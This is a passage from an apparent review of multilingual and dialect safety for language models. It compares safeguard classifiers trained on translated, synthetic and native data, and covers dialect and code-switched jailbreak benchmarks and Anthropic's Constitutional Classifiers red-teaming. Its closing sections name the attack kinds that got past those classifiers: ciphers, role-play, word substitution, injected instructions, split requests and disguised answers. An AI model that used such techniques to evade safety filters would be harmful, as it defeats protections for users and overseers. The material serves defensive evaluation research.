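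DuoGuard, described in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), produces its own training data in each target language. It starts with about two million labelled examples, 81% of them in English. A generator rewrites these in the target language, and a small safeguard classifies the results. The examples the safeguard gets wrong go into its training data. DPO then trains the generator to favour the examples the safeguard got wrong over those it got right, and the cycle repeats.

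They describe this as a game with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The safeguard, with parameters $\theta$, is trained to give each generated prompt $\tilde{x}$ its correct label $y$. The term in brackets is 0 if the safeguard gives that label a probability of 100% and about 2.3 if it gives it only 10%. The generator, with parameters $\phi$, is trained to make this term large, but the last term penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the two converge to an equilibrium at which neither could do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that both models can produce any probability distribution, which real networks can only approximate.

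It also assumes that every rewritten prompt keeps its original label. Suppose the generator turns a harmful request to announce an umbrella ban into a question about whether umbrellas are allowed. The safeguard correctly classifies the question as harmless, but its label is still "harmful", so the system records a mistake. The mislabeled prompt then enters the training data, and the generator is trained to write more like it. Deng and colleagues filter the data and have a model check it to limit such problems. That check would probably be least reliable in a language the model handles poorly.

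The experiments cover only English, French, German and Spanish, none of which is rare. Four of the six tests were English collections that Deng and colleagues translated themselves. The smallest DuoGuard model averaged an F1 of 74.9 in English and about 72 to 74 in the other languages. It beat Llama Guard 3 8B, which is 16 times its size, by more than 10 points on average. Bansal and Mishra later tested a model from this project in Italian, which it had no training data for, and it scored 61.4.

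### Prompts that people wrote

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard of the same name on a more varied set of prompts. The safeguard writes a short explanation before each verdict. They trained it on 30,000 English examples and about 6,000 synthetic ones in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4o-mini translated the prompts and discarded those whose safety label no longer fitted.

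For a later stage of training, GPT-4o-mini also wrote variants with slang and references to local places, food and institutions. To judge how difficult a variant was, the team translated it back into English and measured its similarity to the original. Training started with the variants that came back similar and moved on to those that had changed more. This is an easy way to find prompts rich in local content, but it doesn't distinguish them from prompts that changed because they were badly written or badly translated. Such errors would be more common in a rare language.

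Yang and colleagues describe their five tests as naturally generated or annotated by native speakers. This fits the Aya red-teaming set, whose harmful prompts people wrote in each language. It fits MultiJail and XSafety less well, because they contain the same questions translated into every language. A fourth test is the closest of the five to what users type, because it draws on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

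On WildChat, MrGuard scored an F1 of 91.5 in languages it was trained on and 92.7 in others. GuardReasoner, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B but was trained only on English, scored 80.0 and 82.6 on the same two groups. On Aya, where every prompt is harmful, their F1 scores imply that MrGuard caught about 96% of the prompts and GuardReasoner about 82%. So even a safeguard trained only on English caught most of the human-written attacks in other languages.

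The remaining difference may come partly from the synthetic data, but Yang and colleagues also used a different training method. Their ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, removed stages of training and parts of the reward, but not the multilingual data. Gradually introducing harder variants added only one to two points. DuoGuard did much worse on Aya, where its F1 implies that it caught roughly 30% to 40% of the attacks, though several of the languages were missing from its training data too.

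MrGuard also withstood an attack that hides a harmful question among harmless ones in less widely used languages. Its F1 on MultiJail fell from 96.5 to 92.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1 to 8.7. MrGuard had no training data in low-resource languages, and most of the languages in its tests are widely spoken, so these results are better evidence about human-written prompts than about rare languages.

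Neuwinger and colleagues also used Aya, but their starting chat models were already too safe for the test to show much improvement. The four instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 2.1% of the prompts before the new training and to between 0.1% and 0.5% after it. The Apertus base model improved far more, from 12.2% to 0.1%, but it had not been trained to refuse before. The instruction-tuned version from Apertus's developers gave harmful answers to only 0.7% of the prompts without the synthetic data.

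They also tested whether the models produce toxic language, using PolygloToxicityPrompts, which includes web text that people wrote for other reasons. The training helped two of the four instruction-tuned models and hurt the other two. For example, Olmo's toxicity score fell from 7.0 to 5.7, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 4.4 to 6.1. The training prompts were requests for harmful help, so a model may have learned to refuse them without learning not to continue an abusive comment.

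CREST's results are the clearest warning against choosing a safeguard by its scores on translated tests. Averaged over those tests, the larger version of CREST did better than the smaller one in all 11 lower-resource languages. But on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set of culturally specific prompts, the larger version had an F1 score of 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. DuoGuard had the highest score on Cultural Kaleidoscope, 76.6, although it had the lowest average on the standard English tests. Bansal and Mishra list their dependence on machine translation as a limitation and cite CREST's weaker performance on Cultural Kaleidoscope as an example.

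### Data made for Southeast Asia

Tasawong and colleagues took the opposite approach from CREST and generated a lot of data about the region. SEA-Guard's training set has 870,000 examples for each of eight languages, including English. One model turns each combination of country, topic and other requirements into step-by-step instructions modelled on guidelines for human annotators. SEA-LION, the regional version of Gemma, then writes a prompt in the voice of a local person, and four models answer it.

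Details about the country matter because neighbouring countries can celebrate the same festival differently. People bathe Buddha images at the start of Songkran in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so a text that is correct in one country may be inappropriate in the other.

A model labels each prompt by reasoning about it ten separate times. Each time it picks one of five levels, from safe (0) through sensitive (0.5) to harmful (1), with steps of 0.25. The harm score is the average:

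$$h(x) = \sum_c s_c\,P(c \mid x)$$

where $s_c$ is the value of level $c$ and $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of the ten attempts that chose it. A score below 0.33 means safe and one above 0.66 means harmful. Suppose four attempts choose 0.5, four choose 0.75 and two choose 1. The average is 0.70, so the prompt counts as harmful. If one of the two highest votes dropped to 0.5, the average would be 0.65 and the prompt would count as sensitive.

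Repeating the judgement reveals borderline cases, but it can't correct an error the model makes in all ten attempts. Similar classifiers check whether the prompt fits its country, topic and purpose. The system discards a prompt if its label or country is wrong, or if both its topic and purpose are wrong.

Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 examples each. They rated 79.5% as high quality, with a correct label and natural writing. Another 12.3% had correct labels but weaker writing, and 8.2% were poor in both respects. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English, so the overall figure understates the problem in that language. About 262 of the 3,200 examples were poor. If the four Burmese reviewers read only Burmese examples, then more than 131 of their 400 were poor, which is roughly a third or more.

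The table compares SEA-Guard with other safeguards on *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the regional test described earlier. Scores are AUPRC, and random guessing would score about 50 on the natively written prompts and 22 on those about local norms.

| Safeguard | Native, regional languages | Norms, English | Norms, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 82.6 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 95.5 | 49.9 | 41.1 |
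| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 98.8 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

PolyGuard is SEA-Guard's main rival trained on translations, although Bansal and Mishra note that its data also includes real multilingual conversations. The data contains about 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, and people checked the translations. On norms in regional languages, SEA-Guard 12B scored 20.6 points higher than PolyGuard-Ministral, but on the same norms in English it led by only 9.8 points. So about half of its advantage may come from handling the languages better rather than from knowing more about the region.

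They differ in more than their data. SEA-Guard has about seven million examples in total, and its 12B version is larger. Tasawong and colleagues chose base models that already did well on Southeast Asian languages. They also trained several others, including Llama 3, on 100,000 examples, but only the models they eventually used did well on the tests. The same data can produce a good or a poor safeguard depending on the model. PolyGuard's results also suggest that the model matters, since its 8B version based on Qwen scored 8.6 points higher on regional norms than the 0.5B version.

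ShieldGemma 27B was designed primarily for English, yet it came within 2.3 points of SEA-Guard 12B on regional norms. ShieldGemma is more than twice as large, so regional data may have made up for SEA-Guard's smaller size. Even so, SEA-Guard's 20-point lead over PolyGuard can't come from regional data alone.

SEA-Guard also had the advantage of learning the test's labeling rules. The same team had earlier built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, and both use the labels safe, sensitive and harmful. Other safeguards learned policies that may not cover taboos at all. Training a version of PolyGuard on a few thousand examples with these labels would show how much of the gap comes from the policy and how much from knowledge of the region.

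The model trained on local data also did well on translated tests. SEA-Guard 12B, trained without general safety data, scored 93.6 in regional languages on the general set of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which has no special local content. PolyGuard-Ministral scored 88.3. Tasawong and colleagues report, without giving figures, that adding general safety data in preliminary experiments improved scores on general tests but lowered them on culturally specific ones. They suggest that general topics crowd out local ones. If so, a developer who mixes the two kinds of data needs to test for both general and local harms.

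### Equal amounts of data

A fair comparison would train copies of one model on equal amounts of translated, generated and native data, then test them all on the same native-authored prompts. Comparing the safeguards above can't replace this experiment because they differ in too many ways. Even equal amounts of data can differ in quality, as in the earlier Hindi result, where a small filtered set of translations matched a much larger unfiltered one.

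Bansal and Mishra come closest to a controlled comparison, though they compare only different kinds of translated data. They trained one safeguard on examples translated into Assamese and another on examples translated into Hindi, then tested both in Assamese. The first scored an average F1 of 84.7 and the second 83.9. When they repeated the comparison for Sindhi, the safeguard trained on Sindhi translations scored 85.6 and the one trained on Hindi translations scored 86.1. Translating the training data into the rare language instead of Hindi therefore raised F1 by less than a point in Assamese and did not raise it in Sindhi.

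However, the score depends on the training language. Over 15 South Asian languages, the safeguard trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 and the one trained on Sindhi only 78.0. Sindhi may have scored lower because XLM-R was pretrained on less of it, or because the translations into it were worse. How closely the training and test languages are related also matters. On six South Asian languages, training in Hindi gave 86.3 and training in Chinese 82.7, though on six East and Southeast Asian languages, training in Chinese scored less than a point higher than training in Hindi.

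Deng and colleagues saw a similar effect with their seed data, before generating any synthetic data. Adding French examples to a safeguard trained only on English raised its F1 on a French test from 51.3 to 65.2. It also raised F1 by 12.9 points in German and 7.4 in Spanish. The French examples made the training set larger, which may explain some of the gain.

These results suggest that a developer with a small budget would do better to buy good translations into one large related language than poor ones into the rare language itself. But the Assamese and Sindhi test prompts were machine-translated from English. A scam that exists only in Sindh would appear in neither the training data nor the test, so the comparison can't measure what examples written by Sindhi speakers would have added.

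## Dialects: synthetic data measured against real data

Safety researchers mostly lack comparisons between models trained on synthetic data and models trained on real data, but one exists for Korean dialects. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) built the benchmark KoDialectBench and trained copies of one model on each kind of data. The benchmark tests whether a model can understand and write dialect, not whether it is safe, but the model trained on real data provides a baseline for the synthetic data.

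### Dialect written by rule

AI Hub, a Korean data service, publishes conversations in the dialects of five regions. Its licence lets developers release models trained on the conversations but forbids passing on the data itself, so Han wanted to know how far synthetic data could replace the real conversations.

Han extracted regional markers (words and endings typical of a region) from the real conversations and recorded how common each one was and how reliably it indicated that region. A language model wrote sentences in standard Korean, and a program then replaced standard forms with regional ones. A similar program for Scots might turn "a small child" into "a wee bairn". The number of replacements per sentence followed the pattern in real speech.

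At first the model's text contained too little for the rules to replace, because the model wrote formal prose and the markers came from conversation. Asking the model for colloquial sentences raised the rate at which the rules applied from 39% to 80% of the rate in real speech. But a model trained on the colloquial data was hardly any better than one trained on the formal data, except on scores that counted markers.

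The rules depended on a large real corpus. Rules for a dialect without one would be much poorer, so the results below are probably optimistic for the rarest dialects.

### The recovery rate

Han's measure is the recovery rate, the share of the gain from real training data that synthetic data also achieves:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{synthetic} - \text{base}}{\text{real} - \text{base}}$$

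"Base" is the model's score before any dialect training. A rate of 0% means training on synthetic data did not improve the score, and 100% means it improved the score as much as training on real data did.

The benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 per region, and three tasks. The model translates dialect into standard Korean (comprehension), picks the region a sentence comes from (identification), and translates standard Korean into a given dialect (generation). Han scored both translation tasks with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters the output shares with a human-made reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comprehension, the recovery rate of the model trained on the most synthetic data is

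$$\frac{69.45 - 50.69}{80.14 - 50.69} = \frac{18.76}{29.45} \approx 63.7\%$$

The table gives all three tasks. Identification scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Base | 8,600 synthetic | 26,600 synthetic | 8,600 real | Recovery, 8,600 | Recovery, 26,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 50.69 | 69.61 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 64.2% | 63.7% |
| Identification | 24.7 | 63.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 71.3% | 91.2% |
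| Generation | 45.19 | 58.10 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 67.9% | 72.4% |

The 91.2% for identification required three times as many synthetic examples as real ones, and three times as many training steps. With equal amounts, synthetic data recovered about two-thirds of the gain on every task. Tripling the amount did not improve comprehension, and it improved generation by no more than the difference between two training runs that varied only in their random seed.

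The recovery rate also depends on how strict the score is. Synthetic data recovered most of the gain from real data when roughly correct translations earned credit, but only 42% of it when comprehension answers had to match the reference exactly. On exact matches, the base model scored 2.2%, the model with the most synthetic data 11.6%, and the model with real data 24.7%.

### A score above real data

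Han also scored generation by counting the dialect markers in the output. By this measure, the larger synthetic set recovered 92.3% of the gain in "dialectness" (how much dialect the output contained) and 119.3% of the gain in region match (whether the markers belonged to the right region). The synthetic data apparently improved region match more than the real data did.

The reason was that the scorer and the synthesis rules used the same markers, so the model had been trained on exactly the words that the scorer counted. When Han removed from the scorer every form that the rules could produce, no markers were left for any of the five regions. An ordinary contamination check would have missed this because no test sentence had leaked into the training data.

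To measure the effect, Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the rules, generated new training data, and scored the resulting model only on the withheld markers. Both models in this comparison had 8,600 training examples.

| Measure | Recovery, all markers in the rules | Recovery, a fifth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match, withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
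| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identification | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Generation, human references | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The marker scores fell sharply, but the three measures that don't use the marker list did not fall. A model trained on a different synthetic sample that also lacked the withheld markers gave nearly the same result.

The 8.1% reflects a real weakness in the synthetic data, which taught almost no dialect words beyond those in the rules. The model trained on real data used the withheld markers far more often than the base model did, presumably because the real speech in its training data contained them. But marker scores of 91.8% and 8.1% are poor evidence of whether a model understands the dialect, since comprehension was about the same in both cases.

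Han then kept one model's outputs fixed and changed only the scorer. Dialectness recovery was 84.8% when the rules could produce every marker on the scorer's list, 32.8% when they could produce half, and −54.8% when they could produce none. The last figure is very imprecise because it is calculated by dividing by the gap between the real-data model and the base model, which is small in that case, so any error is magnified. Still, recovery clearly falls as the rules cover less of the list.

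A result above 100% is a useful warning of inflation, but inflation can also be harder to spot. The same flawed scorer produced the 92.3% for dialectness, which looks believable.

All of these figures call for some caution. Han is the only author, the work covers one language and one base model, and no dialect speakers rated the output. The test items come from the same conversations as the real training data, which favours the model trained on that data. In a small trial with six sentences from other settings, that model gave the same answer for all five regions when asked to put a customer-service sentence into dialect. chrF also gives a good dialect sentence a lower score if it differs from the single reference.

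### An inference about safeguards

No experiment has shown the same effect in safety data, so what follows is an inference. An attack generator tends to repeat certain phrasings, names and disguises. A safeguard trained on its output may learn to recognise these, and a test made with the same generator will contain them too. The safeguard would then look robust for the same reason that Han's synthetic dialect looked better than real dialect.

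Suppose a safeguard catches 50% of real dialect attacks without training, 70% after training on synthetic attacks, and 90% after training on real attacks. Synthetic data adds 20 points and real data adds 40, so the recovery rate is 50%. If the developer instead tests on fresh output from the synthetic generator, the three rates might be 50%, 95% and 90%, and the recovery rate would be 112.5%.

Holding back some requests from training, as Neuwinger and colleagues did for MSafeTemp, doesn't remove this problem if the same model writes both the training and test prompts. Han's method suggests a better check, in which a developer withholds a fifth of the slang, names and disguises from the generator, then tests the safeguard on attacks that use them. The effect may well be weaker than in Korean, because a safeguard has to judge a whole prompt, whereas Han's scorer only counted words.

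### Arabic dialects made by machine

The most evidence on safety in dialects comes from Arabic. Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but mostly speak, and often type, in regional varieties that differ in vocabulary and grammar. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic.

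The table shows the ASR, in per cent, for three models built for Arabic, averaged with equal weight over 11 categories of harm. The last column includes a 95% margin of error.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Average of five dialects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4 | 6.6 | −0.8 ± 0.9 |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4 | 12.9 | +1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5 | 25.4 | +3.9 ± 1.2 |

These changes are small compared with the differences between the models. A developer who tested only in standard Arabic would have ranked the three models correctly but missed that Fanar and Karnak did worse in dialect.

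Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model, looked safest in standard Arabic, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.3%, but its ASR rose to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. More than half of that increase comes from intellectual property prompts, where ASR rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%, although there are only 166 of them. Most of the increase therefore has little to do with violence or weapons.

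Judge errors can be severe in rare languages, but they are less of a concern here because the judge rarely had to read dialect. In a sample of 1,440 answers from the three Arabic models, 98.5% were in standard Arabic, even though five-sixths of the prompts were in dialect.

The authenticity of the dialect in the prompts is less certain. Native speakers who audited 120 Egyptian translations rated them 4.85 out of 5 overall. Authenticity scored lowest, at 4.59, because some translations read like standard Arabic with a few words changed. The other four dialects have not yet been audited. If Gemini's Moroccan Arabic is closer to standard Arabic than what Moroccans type, the test will understate the effect of dialect.

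Some of the source collections contained prompts that people had written or adapted in dialect. Most had no dialect labels, so Abdelnasser and colleagues converted them to standard Arabic and then had Gemini turn them back into dialect. This gave every prompt the same six versions but discarded the human-written wording, which they could have compared with Gemini's versions to judge how realistic those were.

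### Arabic dialects written by native speakers

In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write the prompts. The 24,051 examples cover standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects, and include harmful prompts and some harmless ones. They trained a classifier on 70% of the data, starting from a language model trained on dialect tweets, and tested it on 20%. Its F1 was 0.85 for Moroccan and between 0.95 and 0.97 for the other varieties.

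Some of the high scores are suspect because the mix of topics differs between dialects. In Algerian and Palestinian, all the harmless prompts are about adult content and none of the harmful ones are, so a classifier could get nearly every label right from the topic alone. The Moroccan set is a harder test in any language, because it has no adult content and its harmless prompts concern self-harm, violence and harassment, like many of its harmful ones. Standard Arabic and Syrian are a fairer comparison, since they also have harmless prompts on those subjects. The classifier scored 0.96 on both, so the Moroccan dialect itself does seem harder, though the Syrian set also had more than twice as many examples.

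The classifier's F1 for naming the type of harm was even lower in Moroccan, at 0.69 against 0.80 in Algerian, although its accuracy was 81% in both. The F1 is an average over seven types of harm, one of which is missing from the Moroccan data. If the calculation counted the missing type as zero, an average of 0.80 on the other six would become $0.80 \times 6/7 \approx 0.69$, which would explain the whole difference in F1 between the dialects.

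Native authorship doesn't prevent the problem Han found, either. A much simpler classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.93 overall, nearly as high as the best model's 0.95, so most labels can be predicted from wording alone. The same teams wrote the training and test prompts, with two annotators for each type of harm. Testing on prompts by different writers would show how much the classifier had learned about harm and how much about the original writers' habits.

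Zaghouani and colleagues also sent 500 of the prompts to seven chat models and found unsafe answers between 0.2% and 4.6% of the time. The judge tended to miss unsafe answers, so the true rates are probably higher. Failure rates were much higher in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where human raters found that most of seven leading models failed to defend against half of the unsafe prompts. The 801 prompts, curated by people in Arabic, used eight attack strategies, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o. A low rate of unsafe answers to requests written by native speakers is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to native-speaking attackers who use such strategies.

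### Singlish and African American English

For Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, real text is plentiful. *LionGuard* (2024) uses 138,000 texts from local forums, labelled by language models, so the wording is real but the labels are synthetic. *LionGuard 2* (2025) adds a small classifier to an existing multilingual embedding model and beats commercial and open filters on 17 datasets. This is good evidence that local text helps a content filter, though the texts are forum posts rather than attacks on a chatbot.

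General filters can perform very differently on Singlish depending on the type of harm. *Lost in Localization* (2025), the paper on RabakBench, reports that Amazon's Bedrock filter had an F1 of 71.2 on hateful Singlish but 27.2 on Singlish about self-harm. Without scores for the same texts in standard English, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from Singlish.

The data in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gives little support for the "dialect jailbreak" that the paper describes in Singlish and African American English. Haq and Saldías asked models to complete harmless opening phrases from Wikipedia articles, and wrote the instruction in standard English or one of the two dialects. Other versions were in standard English and stated the user's race or nationality.

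Of the two models tested, only Gemma 3 12B ever refused. With about 2,200 prompts per version, it failed to comply 95 times in plain standard English, 116 times in African American English and 16 times in Singlish. African American English drew slightly more refusals than standard English. The large drop in refusals that Haq and Saldías report is mostly relative to the versions that stated an identity.

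Across all versions, about 98% of the failures to comply were "soft", such as asking the user for the full prompt, which looks more like confusion than caution. The researchers wrote only one instruction for each dialect, without help from native speakers, so the low Singlish figure could be due to the wording of that one instruction.

### Mixed languages and romanised text

Many people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching, or type a language such as Hindi in Latin letters. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) generated both kinds of text by machine. They turned 385 harmful English prompts into four versions in each of 18 languages: a plain translation, a mixture with English, a version in another script, and a translation passed back and forth between English and the other language. They tested these prompts on three models with 7 to 8 billion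 parameters.

With plain translation, the average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in the five best-resourced languages to over 70% in the nine least-resourced. The success rate of mixed-language prompts depended less on how well-resourced the language was. Changing the script had the most erratic effect, with success rates near 100% in some languages and zero in others.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because an answer counted as a success unless a classifier labeled it a refusal. A separate check removed garbled answers but accepted anything fluent in English or the target language. An answer that only translated the request back into English, like many that Nguyen and colleagues read, would pass both checks.

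Some of the script results may also be errors. Converting text to Latin letters should change very little in a language that already uses them. Yet in two such languages, the success rate against Qwen2.5 7B was 75% and 90% for plain translations and zero for the converted text. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems a more likely cause than the model's safety training.

Translation noise can move the measured success rate by tens of percentage points. In mid-resource languages, the repeated translations succeeded more often than plain translations, in one case 51% of the time instead of 14%. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps make the wording more natural, which makes the harm harder to detect. But the extra steps could just as well have made the request too vague to be clearly harmful, and the scoring would count a harmless answer to a vague request as a success.

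*IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found the opposite for romanised text. Romanising the prompts lowered the average attack success rate across 12 models in all 12 languages, by between 0.23 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, when models had to follow a fixed output format. *IndicJR* suggests that models struggle to process romanised words because they break them into unfamiliar fragments.

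Hindi is in both benchmarks, so the choice of language can't explain the whole disagreement, but the difference in scoring might. *Minionese* counts a confused answer as a success because it isn't a refusal, while the other benchmark requires a strict format that a confused model is less likely to meet. If scoring is the reason, both results are compatible with models understanding romanised text less well.

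Mixed-language prompts can combine languages differently from the way people do. *Minionese*, like one of the versions that Zhou and colleagues tested, keeps the English sentence and translates only the words that make it harmful. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that native speakers found mixtures built on English grammar less natural than those built on the other language's grammar. Someone who thinks in Hindi would more likely put English words into a Hindi sentence.

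Machine-made mixtures of languages can be fairly natural. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) cites a comparison with human bilingual text in which language models largely followed natural switching patterns, except that they tended to repeat a word in both languages. This finding applies to text that a model mixes freely, not to word-by-word replacement.

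Safeguards also have trouble with code-mixed text. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found that guardrails' detection rates fell on prompts that GPT-3.5 had code-mixed. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), describes weaker safety behaviour in mixed-language settings in general. The weakness is plausible, but its size on prompts written by bilingual people is still unknown.

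### Where native dialect attacks exist

Arabic has the best supply of dialect data. Researchers can request the *ArabicDialectSafety* prompts, which don't cover Gulf, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian or Libyan Arabic. An earlier collection, AraSafe, has 1,254 harmful prompts that people typed into a web page in several varieties of Arabic, but it doesn't label them by dialect.

Elsewhere there is real text but few or no real attacks. Singlish has forum posts, and Korean dialects have licensed conversations. For African American English, even ordinary text is scarce in training data. Earlier research that Haq and Saldías cite put its share at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it. The mixed and romanised attacks in *Minionese* are all machine-generated.

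Arabic therefore offers the best chance to measure a recovery rate for safety. Egyptian, Syrian and Moroccan Arabic each have machine-generated and native-written harmful prompts. A team could train one copy of a safeguard on each kind, using equal amounts and the same harmless examples. It could then test both copies and the original safeguard on attacks by native speakers who wrote none of the training data.

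## Specialised domains, and tests by human attackers

Real attacks can also be scarce because of their subject. Few people try to make chemical weapons, and their chat logs aren't public. In child protection, possessing real examples may be a crime. Developers can generate synthetic attacks in these domains, as they can in rare languages, but they have few real ones to compare them with. The best substitute for that comparison is to train a defence on synthetic attacks and then pay people to try to break it, as Anthropic has done on a large scale.

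### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two safeguard models, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the chatbot's answer as it is written. The researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and content to forbid. For chemical weapons, the allowed list included explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list included acquiring restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote prompts and answers for the items on both lists.

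Models then make this data more varied by translating and paraphrasing the prompts, adding known disguises, and combining these changes. Suppose a constitution for false news forbids fake announcements of bans. A prompt requesting a fake announcement that a mayor has banned umbrellas could be turned into a Khmer translation, a chattier English version and a role-play in Khmer, all labelled harmful. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

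The classifiers generally improved with more data and more kinds of alteration. But Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attacks may make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack works on an unprotected model.

Anthropic tested the finished classifiers on synthetic attacks built around ten questions about chemical weapons, including disguises that were absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by about 24%.

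The team kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, which made the test more demanding. But the team also used its attack dataset to choose the blocking thresholds, so the result is probably slightly optimistic.

### People attack the classifiers

An earlier prototype, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, faced human attackers. Of 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of over 3,000 hours. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports achieved this, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that strict will stop many attacks by accident.

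The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the lower standard. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many items on the scoring list.

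The team also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts, with and without the classifiers. This allows a rough comparison with the synthetic attacks.

| Attacks | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |
| Written by participants | 14% | 0.5% | 96% |

By this measure, classifiers trained largely on synthetic data transferred very well to human attacks. However, the two rows come from different classifiers, the second being the overcautious prototype. An improved version that flagged only 1.74% of ordinary traffic let through even fewer of the participants' prompts, but the participants had not been trying to bypass that version.

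In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful kinds of attack were ciphers, role-play, replacing revealing words with harmless ones, and injected instructions.

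The synthetic test had found no disguise that worked on every question, and people found one within a week. The average success rate gave no warning of this. If a disguise had an independent 4.4% chance on each question, it would succeed on all eight with a probability of

$$0.044^8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about once in 70 billion tries. But the chances are not independent. A disguise that the classifier can't recognise will tend to work on many questions, and a person who notices a weakness keeps working on it. The synthetic attacks therefore gave a fair idea of how the classifiers handle a typical human attack and a poor idea of how they handle the best one. More categories of disguise would not necessarily have helped, since the synthetic test already included ciphers.

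The demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the defence.

### The second generation

Further attacks on these classifiers revealed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it meant little without the prompt, which the classifier checking the answer didn't have. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, they added a simpler filter that checks every exchange first and passes on only the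 suspicious ones. In the final system this filter is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity.

Paid attackers tested each system. The table shows the number of high-risk finds, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts |
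|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage filter with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the counts are very small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. That is better evidence of progress, although the protected model and some of the questions and payments also changed between tests.

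No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage system, but outside experts found one using automated tools and substantial effort. A paid programme that finds nothing may therefore have had too little time or the wrong participants.

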